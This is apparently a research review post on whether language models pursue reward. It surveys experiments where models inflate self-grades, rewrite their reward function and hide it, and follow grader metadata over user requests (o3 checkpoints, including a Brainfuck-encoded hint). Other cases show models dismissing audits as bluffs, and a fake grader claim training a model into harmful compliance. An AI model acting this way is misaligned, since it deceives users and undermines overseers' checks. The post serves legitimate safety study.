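The 60% figure assumes that reward-seekers connect the points with reward. If only a quarter of them do, and the rest behave like instruction-followers, about 19% of reward-seekers take the points. The chance that a model taking them is a reward-seeker is then about 48% instead of 75%, and a refusal lowers the chance only from 20% to about 18%. If no reward-seeker makes the connection, both kinds of model take the points 5% of the time, and neither choice helps an observer tell them apart.

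Repeating the same offer doesn't solve this. A hundred runs would give a precise estimate of how often a model takes the points, but an obedient model and a reward-seeking one could both take them every time.

### Checking the test against models and other measures

Nobody knows the real acceptance rates, so researchers need a way to check that a points test measures reward-seeking. Psychologists have long had the same problem with traits they can't observe directly, such as personality. They call the quality they look for construct validity, which in language-model testing means how far a score supports claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53% of the articles presented evidence of it.

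One criterion is that the test should distinguish models already known to differ. For example, researchers can train one copy of a model to please its grader and another to please its users, then run the test on both. A model given a known disposition for this purpose is called a model organism. Højmark and colleagues checked their own method this way. Doing the same for a points test would replace the invented rates above with measured ones, at least for those models. The rates might not carry over to models that picked up the same disposition during ordinary training, because a small amount of deliberate training may produce only a superficial version of that disposition.

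The other criterion is agreement with an independent measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of two mathematics tests. Their scores should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a geography quiz; otherwise there is little reason to think that they measure mathematical ability in particular. Similarly, a model's readiness to take points should correlate more closely with other signs of reward-seeking than with its general obedience. Højmark and colleagues had a small check of this kind. Redwood Research had trained two models to reward hack and thought that one had become more reward-seeking than the other. Højmark and colleagues' method ranked the two models the same way.

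The most obvious thing a points test might measure by mistake is obedience. Bean and colleagues warn that a benchmark can measure a model's ability to follow instructions along with its intended target, and they recommend testing such skills separately. For the 10-point offer, the simplest control is a prompt that invites the model to give up but doesn't mention points. If the model gives up in 68% of runs without the points and 70% with them, the points explain very little of the behaviour.

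Consistent results are not enough either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can repeatedly produce the same score while missing much of what it is supposed to measure, although one that fails as a general label can still be useful if its score responds to a meaningful intervention. A points test might therefore identify reward-seekers poorly and still show whether telling a model that nobody is scoring it changes what it does. Because consistency is not enough, the independent measure has to work differently from the test. Offers of points and money, for example, would probably give similar results because an obedient model would accept both.

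## How do models treat written scores that are, or are not, their reward?

In-context reinforcement learning relies on a language model's ability to improve its answers using written scores, without any change to its weights. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the next prompt includes the model's earlier answers and their scores.

### Learning from scores in a prompt

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, argued that ordinary language models can learn this way without special training. Each of their prompts contains the task, as many of the model's earlier answers as will fit, and a number labeled "Reward" after each answer. In alternating rounds, they instruct the model to give an answer completely different from all the earlier ones or one that can earn a higher reward. The model gets no feedback other than the numbers.

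One task was the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each number once with basic arithmetic. GPT-4.1 played the game and, under a separate prompt, scored each step 3 if the remaining numbers could surely still make 24, 1 if they probably could and 0 if they couldn't. In an example with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model began with 10 − 4 = 6, which correctly scored 3, because 13 − 9 = 4 and 4 × 6 = 24. It then computed 13 − 6 = 7, which scored 0, because 7 and 9 can't make 24. Anyone reading these scores would know to change the second step.

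The method solved 90% of 100 puzzles in at least one of 50 rounds, compared with 6% in a single attempt. A program checked the arithmetic, so GPT-4.1 couldn't raise the 90% figure by scoring itself generously. The table compares the method with three others. Best-of-N makes many independent attempts and keeps the best, Self-Refine has the model criticise its own answers in words, and Reflexion has it write a reflection on each scored attempt.

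| Method | Game of 24 (puzzles solved) | ScienceWorld (points out of 100) | AIME (problems solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context rewards | 90% | 88 | 47% |
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 | not tested |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 | 43% |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 | 33% |

The method also did well at creative writing, where GPT-4.1 had to write four coherent paragraphs ending with four unrelated sentences. A separate judge preferred its passages to Reflexion's 59% of the time and to Self-Refine's 86% of the time. Its lead was smaller elsewhere. It beat Self-Refine by 5 points on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulated laboratory that awards points for completing parts of an experiment. On the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the openly available model Qwen3-32B gained about 3 percentage points over Self-Refine, which is one problem if the set had 30, as the percentages suggest. With the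 model's reasoning mode on, Self-Refine won by the same margin.

Song and colleagues then tested three changes to the method: setting every reward to 0, keeping only the last three attempts, and asking for a different answer each time without showing any rewards. Each change lowered performance, which they took as evidence that the model was learning from the rewards. But setting every reward to 0 removes information and also labels the good attempts as failures, and asking only for different answers changes the instruction as well as the rewards.

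Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran more direct controls on six models and four benchmarks. They flipped the rewards, replaced them with random numbers, or left them out. The models improved almost as much as they did with the real rewards, even when the prompt told them to reason about the rewards. Shuffled or corrupted attempts also worked as well as real ones. Including a record of attempts in the prompt helped, but neither the numbers nor the content of the attempts seems to have mattered much. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the benefit may be closer to that of ordinary worked examples.

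The two groups agree that models register the numbers. Song and colleagues took past creative-writing answers, labelled each one 1 or 10 at random, and compared these prompts with prompts in which every label was 1. They examined 2,048 attention heads in Qwen3-32B, the components that determine how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text. The attention of 597 heads varied with the label, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Some heads attended more to answers labelled 10 and others to answers labelled 1. Since the labels were random, the quality of the answers can't explain this. The result doesn't show how much use the model makes of the labels, because a network can process a number without using it much.

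Another experiment by Song and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the controls. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write the abstracts. The score measured how much of the real abstract's wording appeared in the model's version. It reached 0.59 over 200 rounds, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44. The model couldn't have remembered these abstracts, so the scores look like its only source of information about them besides the titles. However, the measure doesn't penalize extra words, so a model could raise its score by writing longer abstracts, which might account for some of the gain.

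Flipping the rewards is the most useful control for testing whether models try to maximise scores written in a prompt. If a prompt scores a good passage 1 and a poor one 10, a model trying to maximise the score would imitate the poor passage and get worse. The models that Kwon and colleagues tested kept improving, so either the numbers had little influence on them or they relied on their own judgement of what a good answer looks like. Even a model that did favour high scores might only be following instructions, since the prompt asks for higher rewards.

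Scores in a prompt can also lead a model to cheat. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues gave OpenAI models a task that offered a high score only if the model edited a checklist to make unfinished research look finished. After each low-scoring attempt, the prompt showed the model its reward and asked it to reflect on how to do better. GPT-4o mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 separate single attempts, but did so in 2% of runs that allowed reflection. Other models reached rates of up to 97%, and the more capable ones cheated sooner and more often.

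Honest work could not earn a high score in this task, and the prompt kept asking the model to improve. A model that was just trying to follow the prompt would eventually have no honest way left to improve. In some runs the model seemed to be trying to finish the remaining work, although the prompt said it was too late. The experiment combined a score with an instruction to reflect, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

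### Tips, threats and promises of money

A model can at least use scores given after each attempt to see which answers worked. An offer of a tip for a correct answer doesn't provide that information, so it can help only if it makes the model try harder or answer in a better style.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested the popular advice to offer models rewards or threaten them. They took questions from two hard multiple-choice tests and added one of eight sentences or short stories, such as an offer of a thousand or a trillion dollars, or a threat to punch the model or kick a puppy. Each of five models answered every question 25 times with each prompt. They found no meaningful overall effect. On one test, a story about needing money for a mother's cancer treatment raised the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash by almost 10 percentage points, but it had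 no comparable effect on the other models. A fake email threatening to shut the model down lowered some scores because the model replied to the email instead of answering the question.

Accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35, and Meincke and colleagues could not predict which questions would benefit. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 answers will differ by 36 percentage points or more in about one of every 60 comparisons. One of the tests had 198 questions.

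Economists found the same lack of response on tasks they use to measure human effort. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight such tasks, including adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and solving small Sudokus. Average accuracy was 68.1% when the prompt said there was no payment and 68.6% when it offered 50 cents for each correct answer. Telling the models to act as human participants made no difference either.

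Belotti and colleagues explain this by saying that a language model always makes the greatest effort its design allows, so a promise cannot increase it. Their tests may also have left little room for extra effort, because the models got every addition right and had to fit their reasoning and answer into 2,048 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

An experiment on writing tasks contradicts the general explanation. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted about 94% of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry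 won. For each piece, one prompt offered an outcome the model had ranked high and another offered one it had ranked low.

Judges who didn't know which prompt had produced which text preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Adding a simple appeal to do well raised the figure to 76.8%, with a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced better work in 61% of comparisons. So the models could write better when prompted, and the judges could tell, but promising the models an outcome they had said they preferred did not have that effect.

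Similarly, a model might always choose 10 points over 5 but work no harder for 10. An experimenter who saw only its choices would learn how it ranks the offers but would have no evidence that the points motivate it.

A model's report of its own motivation can also be misleading. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, promising Mistral 7B money raised the motivation it reported before a task from 81 to 85, but its performance score fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01, and it wrote a little less. Some other prompts had similar effects. For example, adding a statement about the task's purpose raised reported motivation and lowered performance.

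### Stated scoring rules and the decision to answer

A scoring rule can also reward good decisions about whether to answer, instead of more effort. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set the reward for a correct answer at 1 and varied the penalty for a wrong one, $\lambda$, from 0.1 to 100. If declining earns nothing, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. The models answered almost everything at every penalty, including on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that they mostly got wrong. Telling them to use their confidence to decide changed very little.

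Wang and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were and applied the formula to the replies. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 mini averaged −0.54 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. It would have averaged −0.09 if a program had used its stated confidence to decide which questions it answered. The model therefore had enough information to do much better, though the confidence it stated may not have been the estimate that influenced its decisions.

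The prompts that Mohamadi and colleagues used with large penalties explicitly told models to give the answer that "maximizes the expected reward". The models still rarely declined to answer, so an unclear goal is unlikely to explain their behavior.

Offering points for declining seems to work better than raising the penalty for a mistake. The prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so a model should answer only if it is more than 70% sure. A second version leaves out the 0.4, which lowers this threshold to 50% if declining earns nothing. In his review of earlier work, Moon reports that how selectively models answered in this study depended far more on the reward for declining than on the penalty, and he suggests that whether there is a reward matters more than its size.

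Moon's own experiments fit that reading. At the same 75% threshold, the models declined 20% of questions under the standard wording, 35% under one paraphrase and 10% under another. A sentence that gave them permission to decline, with no threshold, raised the rate to 55%, and an instruction to be brief lowered it to 9%. Larger models may be more sensitive to the threshold. Moon cites a study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models declined more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

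A stated target can have a large effect on a particular task. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave models engineering problems that were sometimes physically impossible, such as finding the stresses in a disk spinning faster than the speed at which it bursts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 accepted and answered 9 and 13 of 18 impossible disk problems, respectively. With a confidence target in the prompt, they accepted none. The target may have worked mainly by reminding the models that they could decline. Other wording changes also raised refusal rates on one set of problems, but these gains did not carry over consistently to new designs.

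A model trained on stated confidence thresholds may not learn to follow them. Moon trained OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded the stated threshold, using thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a threshold that was not used in training and should have made it answer more. Training on four thresholds produced a more sensible pattern, with 64% answered at 30% and 5% at 75%. But the model's behaviour still depended on the surrounding wording as well as the threshold. When Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, it answered 93% of questions at the 75% threshold.

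None of these tips or rules determined any model's reward, so the small effects give little evidence either way about reward-seeking.

### When the model's own grade is its reward

A grade that the model writes can become its reward if the training program uses it to update the weights. Africa and Ting tested this by training two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in a sentence. In one version of the training, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward still came from the outside measure. In the last version, the model's grade was the reward.

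Africa and Ting first showed why honest work should lose in that last version. Suppose a model can always write a grade of 1, and honest grading earns at most $r$, which is less than 1. Let $\gamma$ be the discount applied to each later round. Writing 1 every time is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. A model that grades honestly once, and writes 1 from then on, gets at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is

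$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r$$

So a model whose honest grades would average 0.2 gives up an average of 0.8 in each round in which it grades honestly. Always giving itself the top grade would earn the most reward, but training can strengthen only behaviour the model already produces at least occasionally. These models already tended to overrate their summaries, so they readily gave high grades.

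Training lasted 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples. When Llama's own grades set its reward, the reward on the summaries rose to about 0.95, which is nearly perfect. Their accuracy was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the outside measure set the reward.

The update rule explains why the summaries suffered. Africa and Ting compared each reward with a running average of earlier ones. Suppose the average is 0.7 and the model grades its own poor summary 0.9. The update then makes both the high grade and the poor summary more likely, because it applies to everything the model wrote in that round. Nothing in the reward favours a better summary. But training doesn't always destroy the model's skill at the task. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

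On the summaries, separating the grade from the reward reduced the inflation but did not remove it. The average grade exceeded average accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when training ignored it. The link to reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the gap, and the rest looks like overconfidence. On film reviews, the gap was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and close to zero or negative otherwise. Grades were most inflated where quality was hardest to judge.

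The models that graded themselves saw the same prompts whether or not their grades set the reward, so the difference between them must have come from the training updates. The models may have learned to write high grades without ever representing them as reward, much as Cursor's Composer could have learned to issue broken commands. Africa and Ting did not test whether the trained models would also accept points for abandoning a task. Such a test would show whether training a model on its own scores makes it value scores elsewhere.

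GPT-4.1 also graded itself in the Game of 24, with a much better outcome. Its scores never changed its weights, so no update could reinforce generous scoring, and an inflated score would only have misled its next attempt. Its success shows that it could judge the steps and use its judgements, but not how it would grade after thousands of updates that rewarded it for high marks. Similarly, Llama's inflated grades don't show how it would have used scores in a prompt before that kind of training.

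Training a model on its own grades doesn't have to make it inflate them. DeepSeek's proof training removed most of the incentive to inflate by rewarding agreement with a separate verifier. Africa and Ting caution that keeping the grades out of the reward entirely may not prevent inflation in more capable models. A model that understands how developers use its self-assessments might inflate them to influence whether it is deployed.

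### Tampering with a reward function

A model may also learn to cheat for real reward and then interfere with a score that isn't its reward. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an early experiment in which researchers trained a model on a series of tasks where cheating earned reward. The first task rewarded it for agreeing with the user's political views, and a later one for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. Finally, the researchers gave the model access to a version of its own code, where it could edit the function that calculated its reward.

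The model rewrote the function to increase its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In 7 of those trials, it also hid what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never tried this in 100,000 trials. Training that rewarded cheating therefore led to a more serious kind of cheating, but very rarely.

The researchers never trained the model on that last task, so the number calculated by the function it edited did not update its weights. Training on grades directly caused Llama to inflate them, whereas the tampering came from a habit or motive learned in earlier training and applied to something that looked like a reward. The researchers had told the model that it was in training and had given it a private space for its reasoning, so it may well have believed that the number counted. Anthropic said that it made no claim about how models in ordinary use would behave, and the models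 it tested are now more than two years old.

Training the model not to flatter users greatly reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. Standard training in harmlessness made no significant difference.

McKee-Reid and colleagues repeated the series of tasks with GPT-4o mini. They had the model generate attempts and trained it on those whose scores passed a threshold, so the written score helped decide what it learned. When the model made one attempt at a time, this training never led it to edit its reward function. When it could see its score, reflect and try again up to five times while generating the attempts, the trained model edited the function in rare cases in two of three repeats of the experiment. McKee-Reid and colleagues note that the experiment was too small to support conclusions about how companies train their models. Without the extra training, scores and reflection in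 the prompt never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini to tamper with the reward function.

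## What happens when a stated reward contradicts the user's request?

In most experiments with written scores, a model that tries to earn more points also does what the user requested. The score and the request conflict when the user asks for one thing and the prompt says that something else earns reward. In the simplest test of this kind, which Schoen described in 2026, the user asks the model for a single number. The test compares three versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

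### Three versions of o3

RL-early and RL-late are checkpoints from earlier and later in the same stretch of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to improve the model's capabilities before any training in safety or good conduct. The production model is the publicly available o3, which had also been through safety training. A difference between RL-early and RL-late therefore suggests an effect of the capabilities training, while a difference between RL-late and the production model could come from the safety training or from anything else OpenAI did in between.

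Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined how the model's written reasoning changed over the same stretch of training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. In the version of the post that OpenAI published, metagaming rose on tests of conduct and of engineering skill. On the conduct tests, the share of answers in which the model said it was probably facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no training on tasks of that kind. In one test, metagaming kept increasing while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

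Early in the run, the model rarely wrote words such as "reward" or "scoreboard". Later it wrote them more often, and more often used them to refer to something outside the scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw very little successful reward hacking in the training tasks over this period, so frequent successful cheating doesn't seem to have caused the change.

The later training had uneven effects. In a test that pushes the model to falsify a log of readings above a permitted limit, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% in RL-late to 0.7% in the production model, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't know whether the log result means the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its metagaming.

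### One number and two instructions

Schoen's team at first thought the model was trying to work out whether each test scenario was real. But the model often correctly recognized that its conduct was being tested, reasoned about the test at length, and misbehaved anyway. Its reasoning kept returning to the grader, the reward, or something similar. *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* therefore removes the scenario. The user asks for one kind of number, odd or even, and a stray block of grading metadata in the prompt indicates that the other kind earns reward. The experimenters can change one line of the prompt at a time.

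Schoen defines the gaming rate as the share of answers that follow the metadata. RL-late had a higher gaming rate than both RL-early and the production model. Rewording the instructions changed the rates considerably, but RL-late had the highest rate under every wording. Højmark and colleagues print an excerpt from one run in which the user wanted an odd number and the metadata rewarded even ones. The late checkpoint explicitly set the user's request aside to satisfy the grader. They chose the excerpt for its clarity, so it does not show how common the behaviour was.

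A short, visible hint may be hard to ignore, so Schoen's team also hid the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight commands. A Brainfuck program prints text by counting up and down to the numeric code of each character. This one multiplies 10 by 11 and adds 4 to get 114, the code for "r", then subtracts 13 to get 101, the code for "e", and continues until it has printed "reward = value % 2". The percent sign means the remainder after division, so an odd number earns 1 and an even number earns 0. By the end of the capabilities training, the model could decode the program in its written reasoning, without running any code, and then give the rewarded number. A model that was only reacting to a conspicuous cue would have had no reason to do so much work to find it.

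To test whether the model had misunderstood which instruction mattered, the team added increasingly blunt statements to the prompt, including one that using the hint would be misaligned and others that the developers didn't want it. RL-late still followed the hint some of the time. Schoen warns against reading such variants too literally, because the model doesn't necessarily believe what it reads in the prompt. If a model is told that writing an odd number will get it shut down and writes one anyway, it may have wanted to be shut down, but it more likely didn't believe the threat.

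The same caution applies to threats of being caught. In one variant, the prompt stated that a certain percentage of responses would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. The model responded somewhat to the percentage but was still willing to follow the hint when a check was almost certain. In another variant, the prompt warned that a human would read the reasoning behind any response that violated the user's instructions. RL-late's gaming rate still didn't fall to zero. In some of these runs, the model convinced itself that the warning was a bluff, writing that "there is no actual human review".

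Suppose the model expects the rewarded number to earn 1 if nobody checks and 0 if somebody does. If it believes the notice that there is a 99% chance of a check, that number has an expected reward of 0.01. Obeying the user would be the better choice if the model thought it had even a 2% chance of earning the same reward, since its expected reward would be 0.02. So a reward-seeker that keeps following the hint at a 99% audit rate either doubts the audit or is nearly certain that obedience earns nothing. The written reasoning about bluffs suggests that doubt was at least part of the reason.

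### What the name of the field rules out

The most informative variant changes the label on the metadata. If the model followed any hint that stood out, the label wouldn't matter. The late checkpoint followed the hint when the field was called "score" or "grade", and this tendency grew over training, as it had for "reward". When the field was called "cost" or "loss", the model didn't produce the number that the hint pointed to. Schoen lists "evaluation" with these negative names, although it isn't obviously negative. It suggests grading, but not that a higher value is better.

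The table gives the answers that several kinds of model would produce if the user asked for an even number.

| Kind of model | Odd numbers earn a reward | Odd numbers incur a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gives whatever number the hint mentions | Odd | Odd |
| Follows the user | Even | Even |
| Wants a high score | Odd | Even |
| Thinks the metadata shows what the developers really want | Odd | Even |
| Has a habit of following fields with names like "reward" | Odd | Even |

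The name change is evidence against the first kind, and the answers to the reward version are evidence against the second. Neither result distinguishes between the last three. A model that understands English can act on the fact that people seek rewards and avoid costs without wanting anything itself. The cost version also creates no conflict, because avoiding the cost and obeying the user lead to the same number.

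The experiment also doesn't show whether the model thought the field was connected to the reward used to update its weights. RL-late may not have had a clear view on this. While working on the log-falsification test, it speculated about how "the evaluation" might score its answer and, in the same passage, about what "the training environment" might check for. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found this kind of switching common enough that they couldn't say whether the model thought it was in training. The result is therefore good evidence that capabilities training made the model more responsive to text about scoring, but weaker evidence that the model believed this text described its training reward.

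In a wider set of tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two checkpoints reasoned about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. At least 7% of the transcripts must therefore contain an action aimed at the grader with no written reasoning about one. The two checkpoints behaved similarly on these tests, without the clear growth seen in the number task.

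### The dispute over the motive

Schoen maintains that nobody can tell what motive produced this behaviour, but the commenter who took RL-late for something close to an episode-reward seeker kept arguing for that reading. The commenter thought that the number task works like an honest test, and that a schemer would hold back on it because developers can easily find methods that remove such a crude hack, mostly for the right reasons. One such method is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to hack without permission. The commenter cited the production model's lower gaming rate, arguing that OpenAI probably hadn't trained o3 on tasks like this one, so the improvement was unlikely to mean only that o3 had become cleverer at cheating.

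Schoen answered that the fix was incomplete. The production model still reward hacks in use, and it behaves better in tests partly because it recognises them as tests. Schoen was willing to bet that this recognition also affected the number task, because the production model discusses the possibility of a test at length when it doesn't follow the hint. The team hadn't yet checked this by resampling, which means regenerating parts of the reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

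Schoen also denied that RL-late was choosing to expose itself, because it often concluded, after long, tangled reasoning, that the shortcut was safe or intended. Sometimes it decided that the developers wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* describes the same pattern in other tests, where the model finds an interpretation under which the misaligned action is what the developers wanted. The commenter wondered whether this explains why the model doesn't adopt a villainous persona, as some models do after training on narrow kinds of bad behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had looked for such a persona in o3 and found none.

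The disagreement then depended on how serious the consequences of getting caught would be. Schoen thought a schemer could reasonably expect to get away with this kind of hack, because developers rarely delay a release or do heavy retraining when a model games a toy problem, and a model might know this. Schoen also suggested that after enough training in which pursuing reward worked, a model with a hidden long-term goal might pursue reward by habit, without thinking about the goal each time.

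Schoen doesn't believe that this checkpoint had a hidden plan, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks to pursue one coherently. The worry is that developers who see a model grab an obvious reward and conclude that it can't be scheming may clear a more capable model on the same evidence.

Schoen's argument is stronger, at least for the number task. The commenter's reading assumes that a schemer would expect serious consequences if caught, but the experiment doesn't establish what the model expected. Adding a more serious threat to the prompt wouldn't help much, since RL-late dismissed the plainest warning as a bluff. The commenter is probably right that the behaviour makes a careful, long-term schemer less likely, but how much less depends on beliefs the experiment didn't measure.

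### Points for a wrong answer

Similar conflicts appear in tests of models from other developers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users didn't intend. Two are multiple-choice questions that state the reward. In the first, the prompt asks a general-knowledge question and says that the grader will give the most points to a particular wrong answer. In the second, the model chooses between a misaligned action that would earn high reward and an aligned action that would not.

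The wrong-answer question was one of the three settings where models exploited the scoring most often, along with a set of easy coding problems and a sales task. Across all eight settings, Grok 4 exploited the scoring most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. Newer models have since replaced all three models.

Choosing the wrong answer doesn't have to mean that a model cares about points. On an ordinary test, the answer that earns the most points is the right one, so the statement about points is also a clue. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance of being correct, C 20%, and B and D 10% each. The prompt says that C earns the most points. If the model thinks that answer keys are right 95% of the time, and that errors fall equally on the other three options, Bayes' rule raises its estimate for C to about 93%:

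$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1) \times \frac{0.05}{3}} \approx 0.93$$

A model that optimized only for correctness would then choose C. This explanation works for questions that are hard for the model but fails for questions it can answer with near certainty. The number task avoids this problem because neither odd nor even is a correct answer.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried telling models directly not to use the exploit. For the wrong-answer question, the added line told the model to choose a correct answer regardless of its score. Across the whole suite, such instructions lowered the exploit rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low, but they didn't eliminate exploits. This drop is consistent with how models usually respond to a clearer request. In the o3 experiment, however, a checkpoint kept following the hint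 after several such clarifications.

The suite's results support the idea that reinforcement learning makes models more responsive to scoring. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model exploited the scoring more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% in the five settings that don't involve coding, including both multiple-choice questions, and 301% in the coding settings. They suggest that the difference may arise because many of the training tasks are coding tasks. If so, training increases attention to scoring most in settings that resemble the training tasks, and the effect would be weaker for points offered in a chat prompt. Part of the increase may also reflect skill, since some of the earlier models couldn't get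 far enough in the harder settings to find the exploit.

### A user who claims to be a grader

A stated reward can conflict with the model's own rules rather than with the user's request. In the opening message of *It's Just a Small Weapon*, a user called John claims to grade the model's training and to mark down cautious answers. This stated reward conflicts with the model's rules when a harmful request follows. In the same message, John asks the model not to report the conversation to OpenAI.

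OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-20b, which hadn't been trained on the claim, gave no harmful answers to a standard set of 313 harmful requests, with or without John's message. This is evidence that a promise of high scores doesn't by itself override a model's refusals, though the request for secrecy may have made the message look like a trick.

The experimenters then trained the model for 150 steps on harmful and harmless requests, each shown with and without John's message. A full answer to a harmful request earned a reward if the message came first and a penalty if it didn't. Partway through, the model also answered up to a third of the test requests without the message, as if it had learned to comply in general. But by the end, it gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the message and under 1% of those without it.

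In this experiment, the claim about grading had become accurate. John didn't exist, but full answers did score well after John's message. The model's written reasoning is consistent with this. Before 94% of the harmful answers, it gave the grader's preference for full answers as a reason to comply. Before 22%, it also remarked that the conversation might be a test but still answered.

The experimenters tested five variants of the message at the end of training. The new behaviour spread to similar messages, including one that made the same claim without any of the original key words, so the model hadn't just memorised a phrase. It spread less to messages that denied the claim, such as one in which the speaker says they are not John and do not score responses. The meaning therefore seems to have mattered, at least somewhat.

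The variant closest to an offer of worthless points has John say that he is off duty, but training never included it or any other false claim about scoring. Training compared the full message only with no message, so the model had no reason to attend to John's disclaimer. A harmful answer to the off-duty John could come from a model that seeks reward and doubts the disclaimer, or from one that learned to comply whenever somebody talks like a grader. The experiment was also a single training run on one small model, and the researchers deliberately paired the message with reward. It shows that training can make a statement about who is grading determine a model's response, whereas o3's capabilities training apparently increased its interest in stated rewards unintentionally.

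## Does a model act on what it believes its real grader rewards?

A model can doubt a scoring rule in its prompt or take it to be a test. To avoid both problems, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their grader by training them further on invented documents. They then gave the models coding tasks without offering points or mentioning which style of code the grader rewarded. A reward-seeker should write the code it thinks the grader rewards, while a model that works for its user should write the same code whatever it believes about the grader.

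Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is a technique for changing a model's beliefs. The model learns to predict thousands of documents written as though some claim were true, and afterwards it tends to answer and act as though it were. Contrastive SDF trains two copies of the same model on documents with opposite claims, then compares how the copies behave.

### Documents from an invented world

Most of the claims concerned Python coding style. A programmer can build a list with a for-loop, which adds items one at a time, or with a comprehension, which is a single expression. Text can go in single or double quotation marks. When something might go wrong, code can catch the error and carry on with a fallback, or it can stop at once. All of these options are legitimate, so a model has little reason of its own to switch between them. Researchers can also easily count how often it used each one.

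Højmark and colleagues assigned preferences about these styles to four authorities. The first was an automated OpenAI grader that scores code during reinforcement learning. The worldwide community of developers who use chatbots to write code stood in for the user, and OpenAI's leadership stood in for the developer. The fourth was European Union law, represented by a fictional Digital Code Clarity Act. It was a control, since a model has no particular reason to think about EU law while writing a Python function.

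The researchers described 24 worlds. In each, one of four authorities had one of two possible preferences on one of three style choices. A language model extracted the individual facts from these descriptions and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles, forum threads and academic papers. In one screencast script, solutions that use comprehensions pass 96% of the grader's quality checks. In the transcript of a company meeting, OpenAI's chief executive calls double quotes a commitment.

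A memo like that isn't very believable, but this may not matter much. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which tested the recipe that Højmark and colleagues adapted, found that models absorbed a false claim better when the documents stated it directly and agreed with one another. Realism mattered much less, and attributing the claim to well-known people or institutions made no clear difference.

The standard recipe also puts a tag in front of each document and mixes in ordinary web text, so that the model doesn't bring up the new claim in unrelated conversations. In early experiments, models trained this way answered direct questions about the authorities correctly but often didn't use this knowledge when writing code. Højmark and colleagues therefore dropped the tag and the web text.

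### Why one belief is not enough

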